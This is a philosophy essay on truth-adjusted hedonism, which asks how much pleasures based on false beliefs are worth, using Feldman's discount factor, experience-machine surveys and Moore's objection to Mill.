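In his 2010 book on happiness, which Skidelsky quotes, Feldman says that if Tom is pleased to be living in Massachusetts, he must think that he is living there. It does not follow that he is. If people could be pleased only about things that were so, there would be no false pleasures and the truth-adjusted rule would never apply. English sometimes suggests such a requirement, since "He was pleased that his wife loved him" sounds odd when said by someone who knows that she doesn't. But Skidelsky notes that this is no odder than saying that a child is looking forward to a visit from Father Christmas.

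In *The Concept of Pleasure* (1967), David Perry argued that enjoying something is different from being pleased about it. As Cohen (1969) explains in a review of the book, someone can be pleased that something happened as long as they believe it did, but they can enjoy only things that exist or are taking place. Perry then had to explain what people enjoy in a pleasant dream, where the events are not real, and he answered that they enjoy dreaming.

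Cohen finds this unsatisfactory and uses a character from the play *Arsenic and Old Lace*, whom Perry also discusses, to show why. The man runs up the stairs with obvious enjoyment, believing he is charging San Juan Hill. On Perry's view, he isn't enjoying charging the hill, because he isn't charging it. Perry also came to hold that we must believe that what we enjoy is taking place, so the man isn't enjoying running up the stairs either. That leaves only something he both does and thinks he does, such as running, and Cohen doubts that this is what he enjoys.

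The man on the stairs is a useful example for truth-adjusted hedonists. If we could always redescribe a pleasure so that its object was true, we could say that people in the experience machine just enjoy having experiences, and none of their pleasures would be false. But redescribing the man's pleasure this way leaves out what delights him. It is more natural to say that he is pleased to be charging San Juan Hill, though he isn't charging it.

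Skidelsky disagrees with Feldman about whether pleasure requires belief. He argues that "pleased that" need not express pleasure, since a boy might be pleased that he received only three strokes of the cane. He thinks taking pleasure in something requires experiencing it but does not require any belief about what it is. In his example, Mary goes to the public gallows to enjoy the execution of the highwayman Dick Turpin, but Turpin has escaped and the hangman has another prisoner. Mary doesn't mind when she finds out, because she just likes watching executions. Her friend Chloe has come because Turpin killed her brother, and she stops enjoying the execution when she learns that the prisoner is someone else.

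Truth-adjusted hedonists can accept that Mary and Chloe have different kinds of pleasure. Until they learn the truth, both watch the same event with the same false belief, but only Chloe's enjoyment depends on who the man is. The truth-adjusted rule therefore discounts Chloe's pleasure and counts Mary's in full. The rule is not meant to assess whether a pleasure is decent, though it may seem perverse that the less sympathetic pleasure counts for more.

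Requiring belief also gives sensible results about fiction. Suppose a reader of *Pride and Prejudice* is delighted when Elizabeth Bennet marries Mr Darcy. If people could take pleasure in a state of affairs without believing in it, the object of her pleasure might be the marriage, which never took place. Her delight would then get the same discount as the businessman's, although nobody has deceived her. If pleasure requires belief, she must be pleased about something else, perhaps that they marry in the novel or that she is imagining the wedding, both of which are true.

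The same goes for daydreams. Strohl points out that the hopes in Plato's argument are expectations and not just wishes, and Szaif likewise separates them from daydreaming. Someone who imagines being rich without expecting it enjoys the imagining and is not wrong about anything. Someone who imagines it while falsely believing the riches are on the way has a false pleasure. With n at 0.1, the daydreamer can get ten times as much welfare from an equally pleasant afternoon. This looks less strange given that the person who expects to be rich probably enjoys the imagining too, and that part of the pleasure is true.

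Some states fall between daydreaming and belief. Skidelsky quotes Virginia Woolf's description of a happy mood in good company, when it seemed that "we are all going to heaven", and says that someone in such a mood entertains the thought without seriously believing it. If taking pleasure in something requires believing it is so, Woolf's pleasure was in the company or in the thought, and it would be pedantic to lower its value because we may not all be going to heaven.

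### Hopes, chances and half-truths

Suppose a woman spends a week looking forward to a holiday, with 5 units of pleasure a day, and on the last day a storm closes the airport. Skidelsky would say that she was enjoying only the thought of the holiday, because people cannot enjoy future events. On that view her pleasure was true, and so was that of Plato's man with the gold. Feldman allows people to be pleased about the future. On his view, if she was pleased that she would be on a beach, her pleasure was false and its 35 units were worth only 3.5.

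This means that a later event can determine how much a pleasure was worth. The storm doesn't change how the woman felt during the week, but if there was no fact that week about whether it would come, there was also no fact yet about how much she was benefiting. Death makes the problem worse. A grandmother may be pleased at the end of her life that her granddaughter will become a doctor. If the granddaughter drops out of medical school ten years later, the grandmother's last weeks turn out to have been less good for her. Many people are drawn to hedonism because it rules out such cases.

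One reply is that people are often pleased about a prospect rather than an outcome. Someone who enjoys having a lottery ticket may be pleased to have a chance of winning, and they have that chance whether or not they win. But this reply doesn't cover every hope. The woman thought she was going on holiday, and she would not have said she was pleased to have a 95 per cent chance of going.

In his reading of the *Philebus*, Szaif argues that Plato is not committed to the view that a pleasure is bad just because it rests on a false belief. People who pursue good and sensible aims are bound to enjoy looking forward to some results that don't come about, and Szaif thinks these pleasures belong among the good things in a human life. A truth-adjusted hedonist could likewise exempt sensible hopes from the discount. But this has the same problem as smaller discounts for well-founded errors, because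 the exemption would be hard to limit to pleasures about the future and would cover the businessman's pleasures too.

Another difficulty is that objects can be partly true. Plato makes a helpful suggestion when discussing a different sort of false pleasure. Wolfsdorf explains that a pleasure can appear smaller than it is when we imagine it from a distance, and greater than it is when we set it beside a pain. When a pleasure appears greater, Socrates says, we should separate the excess and count only that part as unreal.

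We can divide the object of a pleasure in a similar way. Suppose a man takes 10 units of pleasure in having inherited £100,000, but he actually inherited £80,000. Under the simple rule, the whole pleasure is false and is worth 1. Suppose instead we count 8 units as pleasure in the money he has and 2 as pleasure in the money he lacks. The pleasure is then worth 8 + 0.2, or 8.2, which seems more reasonable. Unlike a discount factor that varies with the size of the error, this method needs only one value of n.

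This method works only if his pleasure is proportional to the money. If he is delighted because he thinks he can now buy a £100,000 house, and he has no use for less, all 10 units may be false. We also have to decide how finely to divide the object of a pleasure. Suppose the businessman's company is in fact doing well and his neighbours do respect him, but his wife doesn't love him, and he takes 4 units of pleasure in each. If we count these as separate pleasures, they are worth 4 + 4 + 0.4, or 8.4. If we count them as one pleasure in having all three, they are worth 1.2, because he doesn't have all three. A sensible rule is to divide the object into parts that would have pleased him separately, which favours 8.4 in most cases. Someone who cared only about having a perfect life would get 1.2.

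### True pleasures that depend on false beliefs

The test so far is whether the thing a person is pleased about is as they think it is. This test misses much of the deception in the businessman's life. Suppose his wife holds a dinner for his birthday, his children make speeches, and he has a wonderful evening. He is pleased to be having dinner with his family, and he is, so his pleasure counts as true. Yet he would have enjoyed the evening far less if he hadn't thought they loved him.

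Suppose his day contains 20 units of pleasure, 4 taken in being loved and 16 in things like the dinner, which really happen. With n at 0.1, his day is worth 16 + 0.4 = 16.4, compared with 20 for his undeceived counterpart. Readers who think the deception is a disaster for him will find a loss of less than a fifth too small. If the other 16 units depended on his belief that he is loved, and we discounted them too, his day would be worth only 2.

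We can close some of the gap by describing the businessman's pleasures more carefully. He may be pleased about the dinner only as a sign of his family's love. That pleasure is extrinsic, so Feldman leaves it out of the total for both men. Or he may enjoy it *as* a dinner with people who love him. Skidelsky discusses a similar example from Anscombe, in which Jane enjoys talking to the most handsome man present but would stop enjoying it if she noticed someone more handsome. If the businessman's pleasure is like this, its object is false and the ordinary rule discounts it.

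Skidelsky describes how someone in a happy mood may warm to a dull old gentleman on the bus. The businessman might do the same on his way to work, because feeling loved has put him in a good mood. The old gentleman exists and is just as the businessman takes him to be. A careful description of this pleasure wouldn't mention the businessman's wife, but he wouldn't feel it if he knew the truth about her.

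A natural repair is to discount pleasures that depend on false beliefs, even when their objects are true. *Pleasure and Illusion* (1992), a dissertation on the *Philebus*, sets a precedent by arguing that Plato's false pleasures are false because they would not exist without some connection with illusion, not because they misrepresent anything. The repair works only with the right definition of "depend", and the simplest definitions discount too many pleasures.

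Truth-adjusted hedonism should not discount a pleasure merely because the person would not have had it without some false belief. Suppose a man misreads a timetable, misses his train and meets his future wife in the station café. Without the mistake, he would have had none of the pleasures of a long and happy marriage, but it would be absurd to cut their value to a tenth.

We could instead discount the pleasures that a person would lose on learning the truth. The husband would laugh about the timetable and go on enjoying his marriage, so this definition gets his case right. But suppose Silvio, the man with the undetected cancer, enjoyed a holiday shortly before his fatal accident, believing that he was healthy. He would have been miserable if a doctor had told him about the tumours, so we would have to discount his pleasure in it. Silvio's case was supposed to show that an illness makes no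 difference to welfare if it never affects how the person feels, so a hedonist who accepts this definition gives up one of the best reasons for being a hedonist.

The trouble is that bad news can spoil a pleasure that had nothing to do with it. We should therefore compare the person as they are with a version of them who has no opinion on the matter, and not with one who knows the truth. If Silvio had never thought about his health, he would probably have enjoyed his holiday just as much. If the businessman had no view about whether his family loved him, he would have enjoyed the dinner less. The part of the pleasure that would disappear is the part that the false belief supports. Calling this part D, the contribution of a pleasure with a true object becomes

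(I − D) + n × D

where I is the raw amount, as before. If the dinner gave him 8 units of pleasure and 5 of them came from thinking that he was loved, it was worth 3 + 0.5, or 3.5. The ordinary rule gives 8.

This seems the best version of the repair, though it is hard to apply. A husband with no idea whether his wife loves him would probably be anxious about it, and the anxiety would spoil his dinner as bad news would. So we have to imagine that the question never occurs to him, and it is hard to know how such a man would feel at his own birthday party.

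The repair also discounts some pleasures that seem harmless. Suppose a man is pleased that his wife loves him, and she does, but he became sure of it only because of a love letter forged by a friend. Without his false belief about the letter, he would have been less confident and less pleased. The new rule therefore discounts part of his pleasure, even though he is right about the thing he cares about most. We could restrict the rule to false beliefs that matter to the person, but the letter may matter to him a great deal.

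The repaired rule also discounts many more ordinary pleasures. If a woman sings in a church choir for fifty years and there is no God, the ordinary rule discounts her pleasure in being loved by God. The repaired rule also discounts much of her pleasure in the hymns, the festivals and the company, to the extent that she would have enjoyed them less without her faith. An atheist who adopts the repaired rule has to conclude that her life went much worse for her than an equally happy life devoted to gardening. Some atheists may accept this, but others will take it as a reason to keep the ordinary rule and put up with its results about the businessman.

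Fehige and Wessels argue in *Deception and the Desires That Speak against It* that if welfare consists at least partly in fulfilled desires, having a false belief can itself be a harm, and not just a cause of harm, because people want not to have false beliefs. The businessman's false belief that his family loves him would then be bad for him whether or not it affected his enjoyment of dinner. Hedonists cannot accept this explanation because they deny that fulfilling a desire is good in itself. They have to explain his whole loss in terms of his pleasures, so they need to know how much of the evening he would have enjoyed without the false belief.

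## Whether judgments about deceived lives support a discount

The case for discounting false pleasures is only as strong as the judgment that deceived people are worse off, unless someone finds another reason for the discount. Philosophers used to report their own judgments and assume that everyone agreed. Since about 2010 they have also run surveys, mostly using versions of the experience machine.

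### What a refusal to plug in could mean

Suppose a woman turns down a lifetime on the experience machine. She may think that pleasure benefits her less when the things she is pleased about are not so, which is the judgment truth-adjusted hedonists need. But she may also refuse because she cares about something besides her own welfare, such as the children she would leave behind, because she is afraid the machine will break down, or because she doesn't want to leave the life she knows. If she refuses for her children's sake or out of fear, she can consistently believe that false pleasure benefits her as much as true pleasure.

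She may also think that she would lack love itself, as some readers think the businessman does. That view would support a theory with several basic goods rather than a discount on pleasure.

Nozick told readers to set irrelevant worries aside, but many people don't. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, offered 79 first-year students the machine as Nozick first described it and asked for their reasons. Reality was the choice of 66 students (84 per cent). According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 34 per cent of those who refused the machine rejected some condition of the case, for example by worrying that it would malfunction. Others said that they had responsibilities to other people, or that coming out every two years would be depressing. Weijers also classed complaints that the machine was scary or unnatural as overreactions.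 This seems unfair, since its artificiality was one of Nozick's own reasons for refusing.

Philosophers seem to be no better at accepting the case as described. In a 2018 study by Guido Löhr, also described in the encyclopedia, 46 per cent of the philosophers who chose reality gave reasons that ignored or exaggerated parts of the case, compared with 39 per cent of laypeople. One philosopher, for example, wrote, "I cannot ignore my husband and son."

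These answers matter for an argument in a set of slides by Weijers and Nicholls. The argument is that if hedonism were true, the vast majority of reasonable people would connect to the machine, and since they would not, hedonism is false. The first premise assumes that reasonable people always choose what is best for themselves, but someone who stays out of the machine for her husband and son may be reasonable and know that she is giving up some welfare.

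The same difficulty affects the largest set of answers. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, from its 2020 survey of philosophers, 77 per cent of 1,642 respondents leaned towards not entering the experience machine and 13 per cent towards entering. Bourget and Chalmers write in *Editors' thoughts* that perhaps they should have asked whether it is rational to enter, and that they left readers to fill in the details of the machine. A question about whether entering is rational would not have been about welfare either.

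### People who are already in the machine

In a 2010 study, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the choice. He asked participants to imagine learning that they had spent their lives in an experience machine, then asked whether they would like to leave. The Chronicle of Higher Education reports that they were undergraduates who had not studied philosophy. Some heard nothing about their real lives. Others heard that they were prisoners in a maximum security prison in West Virginia, or multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

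Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, reports that 87 per cent of participants who would have woken up in prison preferred to stay on the machine, as did 50 per cent of those who would have woken up rich in Monaco. De Brigard explained the results by status quo bias, an irrational preference for things to stay as they are. On this explanation, people who refuse Nozick's offer are attached to the life they have, and would be just as attached to it if it were simulated. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still defends this view and adds that risk aversion may also influence the choice.

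The prison result gives this explanation little support. Prison is so unpleasant that a hedonist would stay on the machine, and so would most truth-adjusted hedonists, because even heavily discounted pleasure is better than misery. The encyclopedia presents the 13 per cent who chose reality as the result for the reversed machine in general, but that figure comes from the prison version alone.

In the Monaco case, half the students turned down a rich artist's life that was both pleasant and real. Neither ordinary nor truth-adjusted hedonism predicts this, unless the students thought their present lives were much more pleasant. Attachment to a familiar life would explain it, but each group had only 24 students, so the true share who would refuse could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 70 per cent.

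The attachment also need not be a bias. *There's No Place Like Home* (Weijers 2019) describes a rival explanation from Basil Smith, who thinks it is rational to hold on to people and places one values. Leaving the machine means losing everyone one knows. When De Brigard told students that life outside was not at all like their life so far, 59 per cent chose to stay. Smith gave a more varied group from two countries a similar scenario that put more emphasis on having to start again, and 71 per cent chose to stay.

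Rowland and Weijers both point out that reversing the choice also cannot remove status quo bias. It makes the machine the status quo, so any bias now favours the machine. *How the Experience Machine Works*, a 2011 blog post, objects more generally that De Brigard misunderstood the structure of Nozick's argument and the comparison it requires.

### Choosing for a stranger, and taking a pill

Weijers tried to write a scenario that favoured neither side. A stranger called Boris has just learned that he spent half his life in reality and half on an experience machine, without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened on the machine. He must now choose reality or the machine for the rest of his life, and will forget having chosen. Participants had to say which choice would be best for Boris himself, ignoring the effects on other people and assuming that the machine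 always works.

Of the 77 students who read this version, about 55 per cent chose the machine for Boris, compared with 16 per cent who chose it for themselves in Nozick's version. In *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) attributed 16 percentage points of the difference to removing irrelevant details from Nozick's scenario, 12 to having people choose for a stranger, and another 12 to the stranger having already spent half his life on the machine. Weijers concluded that the new scenario gives no strong evidence for or against theories on which only mental states matter to welfare.

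Rowland objects that life on Weijers's machine is "vastly more enjoyable" than life outside it. Someone can think that reality is good for Boris and still prefer the machine for him because it gives him so much more pleasure. Someone who discounts false pleasure can also prefer the machine, unless the discount is severe. So we can't count the 55 per cent who chose the machine as opponents of a discount.

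The other 45 per cent are a bigger problem for hedonists. They were choosing for a stranger, had been told to ignore his family, and knew the machine would give him far more pleasure, yet they still chose reality. Some may not have followed the instructions, but hedonists need this to be true of nearly all of them.

In 2018, Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven compared the machine with two less disruptive offers, a pill that gives pleasant experiences and a pill that improves a person's overall functioning. The encyclopedia reports that 29 per cent of people accepted the machine and 53 per cent accepted the experience pill. People may have preferred the pill because technology frightens them less in that form. The preference is also what we'd expect from people who discount false pleasure, because, as the encyclopedia points out, the pill changes how people feel without changing what they perceive.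 Someone who takes it still has a real family and a real job. If it makes her more pleased about them, her pleasures are true, and a truth-adjusted hedonist would count them in full.

Weijers's 2018 slides also report a survey about the loss of relationships. He asked 140 American adults whether it would be best for themselves to accept a permanent place on a machine that would give them vastly more enjoyable lives, with simulated versions of their favourite people, and 42 per cent said they should accept. He told another 101 people that all their family and friends had already accepted places on machines of their own and would never be in contact with them again. In this group, 68 per cent said they should accept.

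Weijers concludes that reality matters less to people than he thinks Nozick supposed, and that relationships matter more. But a truth-adjusted hedonist would predict a shift in the same direction, because losing your family makes life outside less pleasant. Suppose you would have 100 units of true pleasure with your family and 60 without them, and the machine would give you 400 false units. At n = 0.2, the machine life is worth 80, so you should refuse if your family is still outside and accept if they are gone.

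### Comparing two equally pleasant lives

All these surveys ask people to choose, so their answers also reflect fears, duties and attachments that have nothing to do with how good each life would be for the person living it. Eden Lin argued in 2016 that we should instead compare two lives that are exactly alike in experience, one lived in reality and the other on a machine. Roger Crisp had proposed a similar comparison ten years earlier, between a person who writes a great novel, makes important discoveries and finds love, and someone on a machine who has the same experiences.

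The two lives contain equal pleasure, so a hedonist must judge them equally good. If we judge the real one better for the person, extra pleasure can't explain why. Neither can status quo bias, since nobody is asked to switch lives. The comparison also tests the discount more directly than Nozick's offer does. When pleasure is equal, any discount makes the machine life worse, whereas someone who accepts a moderate discount may still take Nozick's offer because the machine provides more pleasure.

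Rowland asked 81 people about a version of the Boris story in which Boris had enjoyed both halves of his life equally and would be just as happy in reality as on the machine. Seventy-three said he should choose reality. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had either ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

The participants could not answer that the two lives were equally good. The encyclopedia describes this as a mistake serious enough to undermine the study. Rowland replies in a footnote that participants also had to explain their answers, and only one of the 73 said it made no difference. Most said that reality matters in itself. He adds that people who thought the lives equal would probably have split evenly between the two answers.

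That last assumption seems wrong, because of what Weijers and Nicholls call the freebie problem. When both lives are equally pleasant, choosing the real one sacrifices no pleasure, so anyone with the slightest doubt about hedonism should choose it. Suppose someone is 99 per cent sure that false pleasures count in full, and thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that they count for only a tenth as much. If both lives contain 100 units of pleasure, she should expect the machine life to be worth 99.1 and the real one 100. She'll choose reality every time, although she is almost certain that hedonism is true. A better survey would ask which life is better for Boris and allow the answer "neither".

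People may also prefer the real life for moral reasons. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer point out that Crisp's novelist contributes something to the world while the machine user contributes nothing, and they think this affects which life we call better. Comparing lives that do equally little for others would partly avoid the problem, but Crisp's example does not do this.

### How people rate a deceived man

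Some psychologists and philosophers have asked people to rate a deceived life instead of choosing one. The blog post *The Folk Concept of Happiness, Revisted* (2009) describes an early study by the philosopher Daniel Haybron about a man who thinks everything in his life is going well when it is going catastrophically badly. Participants said that he was happy but did not have well-being. This roughly fits truth-adjusted hedonism, although denying that he has well-being seems more severe than discounting his pleasure.

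Haybron and Markus Kneer later found a much smaller effect. In *The Folk Theory of Well-Being*, Bronsteen, Leiter and colleagues describe a study in which participants read about a man who is cheerful and satisfied only because he does not know that his family and friends despise him. Before and after learning of the deception, some participants rated how happy he was, and others rated how well he was doing or whether he had a good or enviable life. All of these ratings depended mainly on how he felt, though the deception affected ratings of "doing well", "good life" and "enviable life" more than ratings of "happy".

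Kneer and Haybron also paired good and bad circumstances with good and bad states of mind. Circumstances had a "sizeable" effect, but a much smaller one than states of mind. In *Happiness and well-being* (2024), they conclude that all the terms they tested are far more sensitive to psychological conditions than to external ones. This suggests that ordinary people would accept the truth-adjusted hedonist's discount, but perhaps not one as severe as 0.1.

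The ratings do not show that people discount the man's pleasure, however, because people may think that being despised is bad for him in itself. Bronsteen and colleagues provide some evidence that people think this. In one of their studies, 1,253 people read about Richard, a painter, investor or footballer, and rated how well his life went for him from 1 to 7. The average was 3.9 when the story said he was sad throughout his life and 6.7 when it said he was happy. When the story kept him equally happy and changed only his success, the average still rose from 5.4 to 6.7.

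Neither the successful nor the unsuccessful Richard is deceived, so a truth-adjusted hedonist has no grounds for giving them different scores. Participants may have imagined the successful Richard as happier despite what the story said. If they did not, they were counting success as good for him apart from his pleasure, and people who think this about success would probably think it about love too. A second study of 1,128 people compared goods directly. On average, participants gave 5.0 to happy but unsuccessful people and 3.9 to successful but unhappy people. This fits the view that pleasure matters most but is not the only thing that matters.

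### Explaining the judgments away

Hedonists can accept that people think deceived lives are worse, but argue that the cause of this judgment makes it poor evidence about welfare. Matthew Silverstein argued in 2000 that the desire for contact with reality comes from the pursuit of pleasure. People usually get more pleasure when they know what is going on, so they come to want contact with reality, as a miser comes to want money he will never spend. The miser's desire is sincere, but it doesn't show that money is good in itself.

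Silverstein relies on the claim that pleasure shapes all our desires, but according to the encyclopedia, the experience machine looks like evidence against this claim. People who turn the machine down give up pleasure, so Silverstein has to suppose that an unconscious desire for pleasure lies behind their conscious choice to have less of it. It is easier to accept the weaker claim that the link with pleasure explains only part of the preference for reality. If that is right, we have a reason to make the discount smaller, but not to drop it.

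In a 2009 reply that does not depend on any theory of motivation, Sharon Hewitt argues that thought experiments elicit judgments we make before reflecting, and that we cannot see where these judgments come from, even when we reflect on them later. We therefore can't assume that they track what is good in itself. In ordinary life, a man whose wife despises him usually suffers for it, because she is cold to him or he finds out. A reader may accept that the deceived businessman never suffers and still react to him as they would to an ordinary betrayed husband.

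If Hewitt is right, the reader's explanation of the judgment is not much help, because people who say that reality matters in itself may be mistaken about what moved them. But her argument applies equally to judgments that favour hedonists, including the judgment that Silvio's undetected cancer made his life no worse. A hedonist who uses her argument to dismiss the judgment about deceived lives has to give up the one about Silvio too, or explain why it is more reliable.

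Feldman replies that objectors judge the deceived life as observers, which is another explanation of this kind. We know what the businessman's wife is doing and feel pity or embarrassment on his behalf, but he feels neither. If we imagine living his life, we find nothing in it to regret.

This is a useful warning against treating our discomfort as a pain in his life. As an argument for hedonism, though, it comes close to assuming its conclusion. The businessman and his counterpart can't tell their lives apart from the inside, so if we must judge them from the inside, we will find them equal. A critic of hedonism thinks that some facts about how well a person is doing are hidden from that person. Only an observer who knows these facts could take them into account.

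Kagan himself doubted that the deceived businessman was worse off. In *Me and My Life* (1994), he distinguished between how well a person's life is going and how well off the person is. He suggested that a person consists of a body and a mind, so nothing can make someone worse off without changing one or the other. The wife's secret affair changes neither. It may make the businessman's life worse while leaving him as well off as a counterpart who was not deceived.

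If Kagan is right, people who prefer the undeceived life aren't mistaken, but their judgment doesn't support a discount on welfare. Defenders of the discount can question whether harm always requires a change in body or mind. A woman becomes a widow when her husband dies abroad, even before she hears about it, and perhaps she can become worse off in the same way. Kneer and Haybron's participants don't seem to have drawn Kagan's distinction, since learning of the deception affected their ratings of both "doing well" and "good life". But people who have never considered the distinction could hardly be expected to answer in line with it.

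Hewitt's and Kagan's arguments leave the hedonist in a better position than Nozick's readers once supposed, but nearly everyone still prefers reality when a deceived life and a real one are equally pleasant. Neither fear of change nor the promise of extra pleasure can explain that preference. The simplest explanation is that people think contact with reality, or something that comes with it, is good for a person. Truth-adjusted hedonism fits this explanation, but theories that count love or knowledge as goods in themselves fit it at least as well.

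### Whether a survey could measure the discount

Even someone who accepts the discount can't get a value for n from these results. The table shows what participants knew about how pleasant the two lives would be.

| Survey | Pleasure in the two lives | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|
| De Brigard, prison | Far less in reality | 87% |
| De Brigard, Monaco | Plenty in reality, no comparison given | 50% |
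| Weijers, stranger | Vastly more on the machine | 55% |
| Weijers, own life | Vastly more on the machine | 42% |
| Rowland, stranger | Equal | 10% |

Rowland's participants could have had any discount factor below 1. Weijers's participants knew that the machine was more enjoyable, but not by how much. Someone who chooses the machine must have a factor above 0.1 if they read "vastly more" as ten times more, or above 1/3 if they read it as three times more.

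A better survey would offer the same person two, three, five and ten times as much pleasure on the machine and record where she switched from refusing to accepting. This would work only if the discount were her sole reason for refusing. Suppose her true factor is 0.5, but she is also nervous about the machine and refuses anything less than four times as much pleasure. We would then estimate her factor at 0.25, mistaking her nervousness for part of the discount.

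We would also need to check that people discount false pleasure, rather than adding a fixed bonus for reality. Suppose someone is indifferent between 100 true units and 200 false ones. She may be multiplying false pleasure by 0.5, or adding 100 to any life spent in reality. To find out, we could ask her how many false units would match 1,000 true ones. If she multiplies by 0.5, she will say 2,000, but if she adds 100, she will say 1,100. Someone who adds a bonus thinks that reality is good in itself, and so is not a hedonist of any kind.

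Ratings like those of Bronsteen and colleagues cannot replace such a series of offers. If learning of a deception lowered a man's rating from 6 to 5 on a scale from 1 to 7, we could not conclude that his pleasures were worth five-sixths as much, because renumbering the same scale from 0 to 6 would change the ratings to 5 and 4 and the fraction to four-fifths.

Suppose someone ran the better survey and found that most people switched at about three times the pleasure. A truth-adjusted hedonist could reasonably use 1/3 as the factor that best fits common opinion. Some people would still switch at once and others would refuse every offer, and the hedonist would have to say that both groups were wrong about the value of false pleasure. The survey could not show that they were wrong, since it would only have counted how many people disagreed with them.

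## Whether the adjusted theory is still hedonism

Truth-adjusted hedonists multiply the value of false pleasures by a discount factor instead of adding value for contact with reality, and claim that this keeps them within hedonism. Many philosophers doubt this because they suspect that anyone who gives a true pleasure more weight than an equal false one has already accepted that something besides pleasure is good. G. E. Moore made this objection to John Stuart Mill's theory of higher pleasures a century before Feldman's book.

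### Moore's objection to Mill

Jeremy Bentham judged pleasures by their quantity alone, and thought that the game of push-pin was as good as poetry if it gave as much pleasure. Mill thought quality mattered too. In a passage that Gibbs (1986) quotes in *Higher and Lower Pleasures*, he writes that it would be absurd to consider quality when judging everything else but only quantity when judging pleasures. To find out which of two pleasures was better in quality, he relied on the preferences of people who had experienced both.

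Moore replied to Mill in section 48 of *Principia Ethica* (1903). He argued that if two pleasures are equal in quantity but one is better, the extra value must come from something else that the better one has. This something else must be good in itself, so pleasure is not the only good. He compared Mill to a person who says that only colour is good, and who could therefore have no reason to prefer red to blue, since both are equally colours.

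Guy Fletcher (2008) thinks Moore was unfair to Mill, and Moore's argument does seem too quick. Hedonists agree that a long pleasure is better than a short one of the same intensity, but they don't think duration is good in itself. So a feature of a pleasure can affect its value without being a second good. Moore could answer that a long pleasure contains more pleasure, while a higher pleasure of equal quantity does not. Mill could reply that quality, like intensity, is part of what a pleasure is like for the person who has it. Two people with exactly similar experiences would then still be equally well off.

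At a discount factor (n) of 0.1, the deceived businessman's 8 units of pleasure in his wife's love are worth 0.8, while his undeceived counterpart's are worth 8. Truth-adjusted hedonists cannot justify this difference by appealing to the preference of someone who has experienced both pleasures, because the two feel the same. The only relevant difference is that the undeceived man's wife loves him. Moore would conclude that truth-adjusted hedonists think it good in itself to be in touch with the facts.

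### Feldman's definition of hedonism

Whether Moore's conclusion follows depends partly on what hedonism is. In his 2001 entry on hedonism, Feldman wrote that hedonists think a life is better the more favourable its balance of pleasure over pain. By this description, truth-adjusted hedonists are not hedonists, because they may think that a machine life with 300 units of pleasure is worse than an outside life with 100, although neither contains any pain. In his 2004 book, Feldman uses a more exact definition to defend the claim that all the theories he constructs there are forms of hedonism.

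Feldman starts from the idea that some things are good only because of the value of their parts. A good holiday might be good because of the good days in it, and a good day because of the good moments. If we keep dividing, we reach the basic bearers of value, states whose value doesn't come from the value of anything smaller. For simplicity, he assumes that each lasts for a minimal interval of time.

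On Feldman's definition, a theory is a form of hedonism if all its basic bearers of value are pure attributions of pleasure or pain. An attribution is pure if its only content is that a certain person is pleased or displeased about a certain thing, to a certain degree, at a certain time. For example, that Ann is now pleased to degree 8 that it is snowing is a pure attribution of pleasure, but it would no longer be pure if it included her having many friends, because that is a fact about something other than her pleasure.

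This definition limits which things can have basic value, but not how much they have. Feldman can therefore reply to Moore that Mill was a hedonist. Mill thought that pleasures differed in value, but he gave basic value only to pleasures and pains.

Moore might still ask how two equal pleasures can differ in value if a thing's intrinsic value depends only on its intrinsic features, those it has in itself and not through its relations to other things. Feldman answers, in a passage Berkovski quotes, that with "a certain amount of conceptual leeway" we can treat the object of a pleasure as part of the episode. Pleasure in poetry and pleasure in push-pin then differ in themselves, even if they are equally intense.

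Feldman also concedes that, under truth-adjusted hedonism, welfare does not supervene on mental states. Two people can be alike in every mental state and still differ in welfare, because one of them is pleased about something that is not so. He doesn't think this disqualifies the theory as hedonism, since his definition of hedonism does not include supervenience on mental states.

Feldman's definition, like the one Bramble uses, counts the view that pain is good and pleasure bad as a form of hedonism. Neither philosopher is much troubled by this, and it is easy to add that pleasure must be the good one.

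Leonard Katz makes a more serious complaint in his review of Feldman's book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. He thinks the guiding idea of hedonism is that a life gets better only by containing more pleasure or less pain. According to Katz, Feldman never shows that the adjusted theories respect this idea, but seems to define the problem away. Katz adds that Feldman had already conceded that these theories judge a pleasure's worth by standards unrelated to pleasure.

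A theory could count a pleasure ten times as much if the person who has it owns land. Only pleasures and pains would have basic value on this theory, but nobody would call it hedonism. Feldman can exclude it by requiring that a pleasure's value depend on its intrinsic features, since owning land is no part of being pleased that it is snowing. But then truth can affect a pleasure's value only if it is also an intrinsic feature of the pleasure.

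### Whether truth is part of the pleasure

Putting the object inside the episode works well for Mill's higher pleasures. If poetry is nobler than push-pin, this is because of what poetry and push-pin are like, so every pleasure in poetry has the nobler object. But it doesn't work for truth. The businessman and his counterpart are both pleased that their wives love them, so putting the object inside each man's episode adds the same thing to both. The episodes still don't differ, because the difference between the men is whether their wives do love them, which depends on how their wives feel.

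This suggests that the basic bearers of value in the truth-adjusted theory are conjunctions of a pleasure and a fact about the world. The state worth 8 is that the man is pleased that his wife loves him *and she does*, while the state worth 0.8 is that he is pleased that she loves him *and she does not*. Neither is a pure attribution of pleasure, since each also includes a fact about whether his wife loves him. So the truth-adjusted theory fails Feldman's own test for hedonism.

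Feldman could reply that the value belongs to the pleasure alone, and that the fact about the wife only helps determine how much value it has. But then he would have to abandon the principle that intrinsic value depends on intrinsic features, and with it his reason for excluding the theory about landowners. It seems more natural to give the value to the conjunction of the pleasure and the fact. If we know only that a man is pleased to degree 8 that his wife loves him, we can't say what the pleasure is worth until we also know whether she does.

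A similar issue arises for theories that base welfare on attitudes such as desire. Pallies distinguishes the view that only the objects of our attitudes are good for us from the combo view, which gives value to an attitude and its object in combination. If its basic bearers of value are conjunctions of a pleasure and its object, truth-adjusted hedonism is a combo view about pleasure that gives less value to pleasures whose objects are missing. Pallies also says that hedonic subjectivism, a theory that gives pleasure a central role in welfare, is not a form of hedonism.

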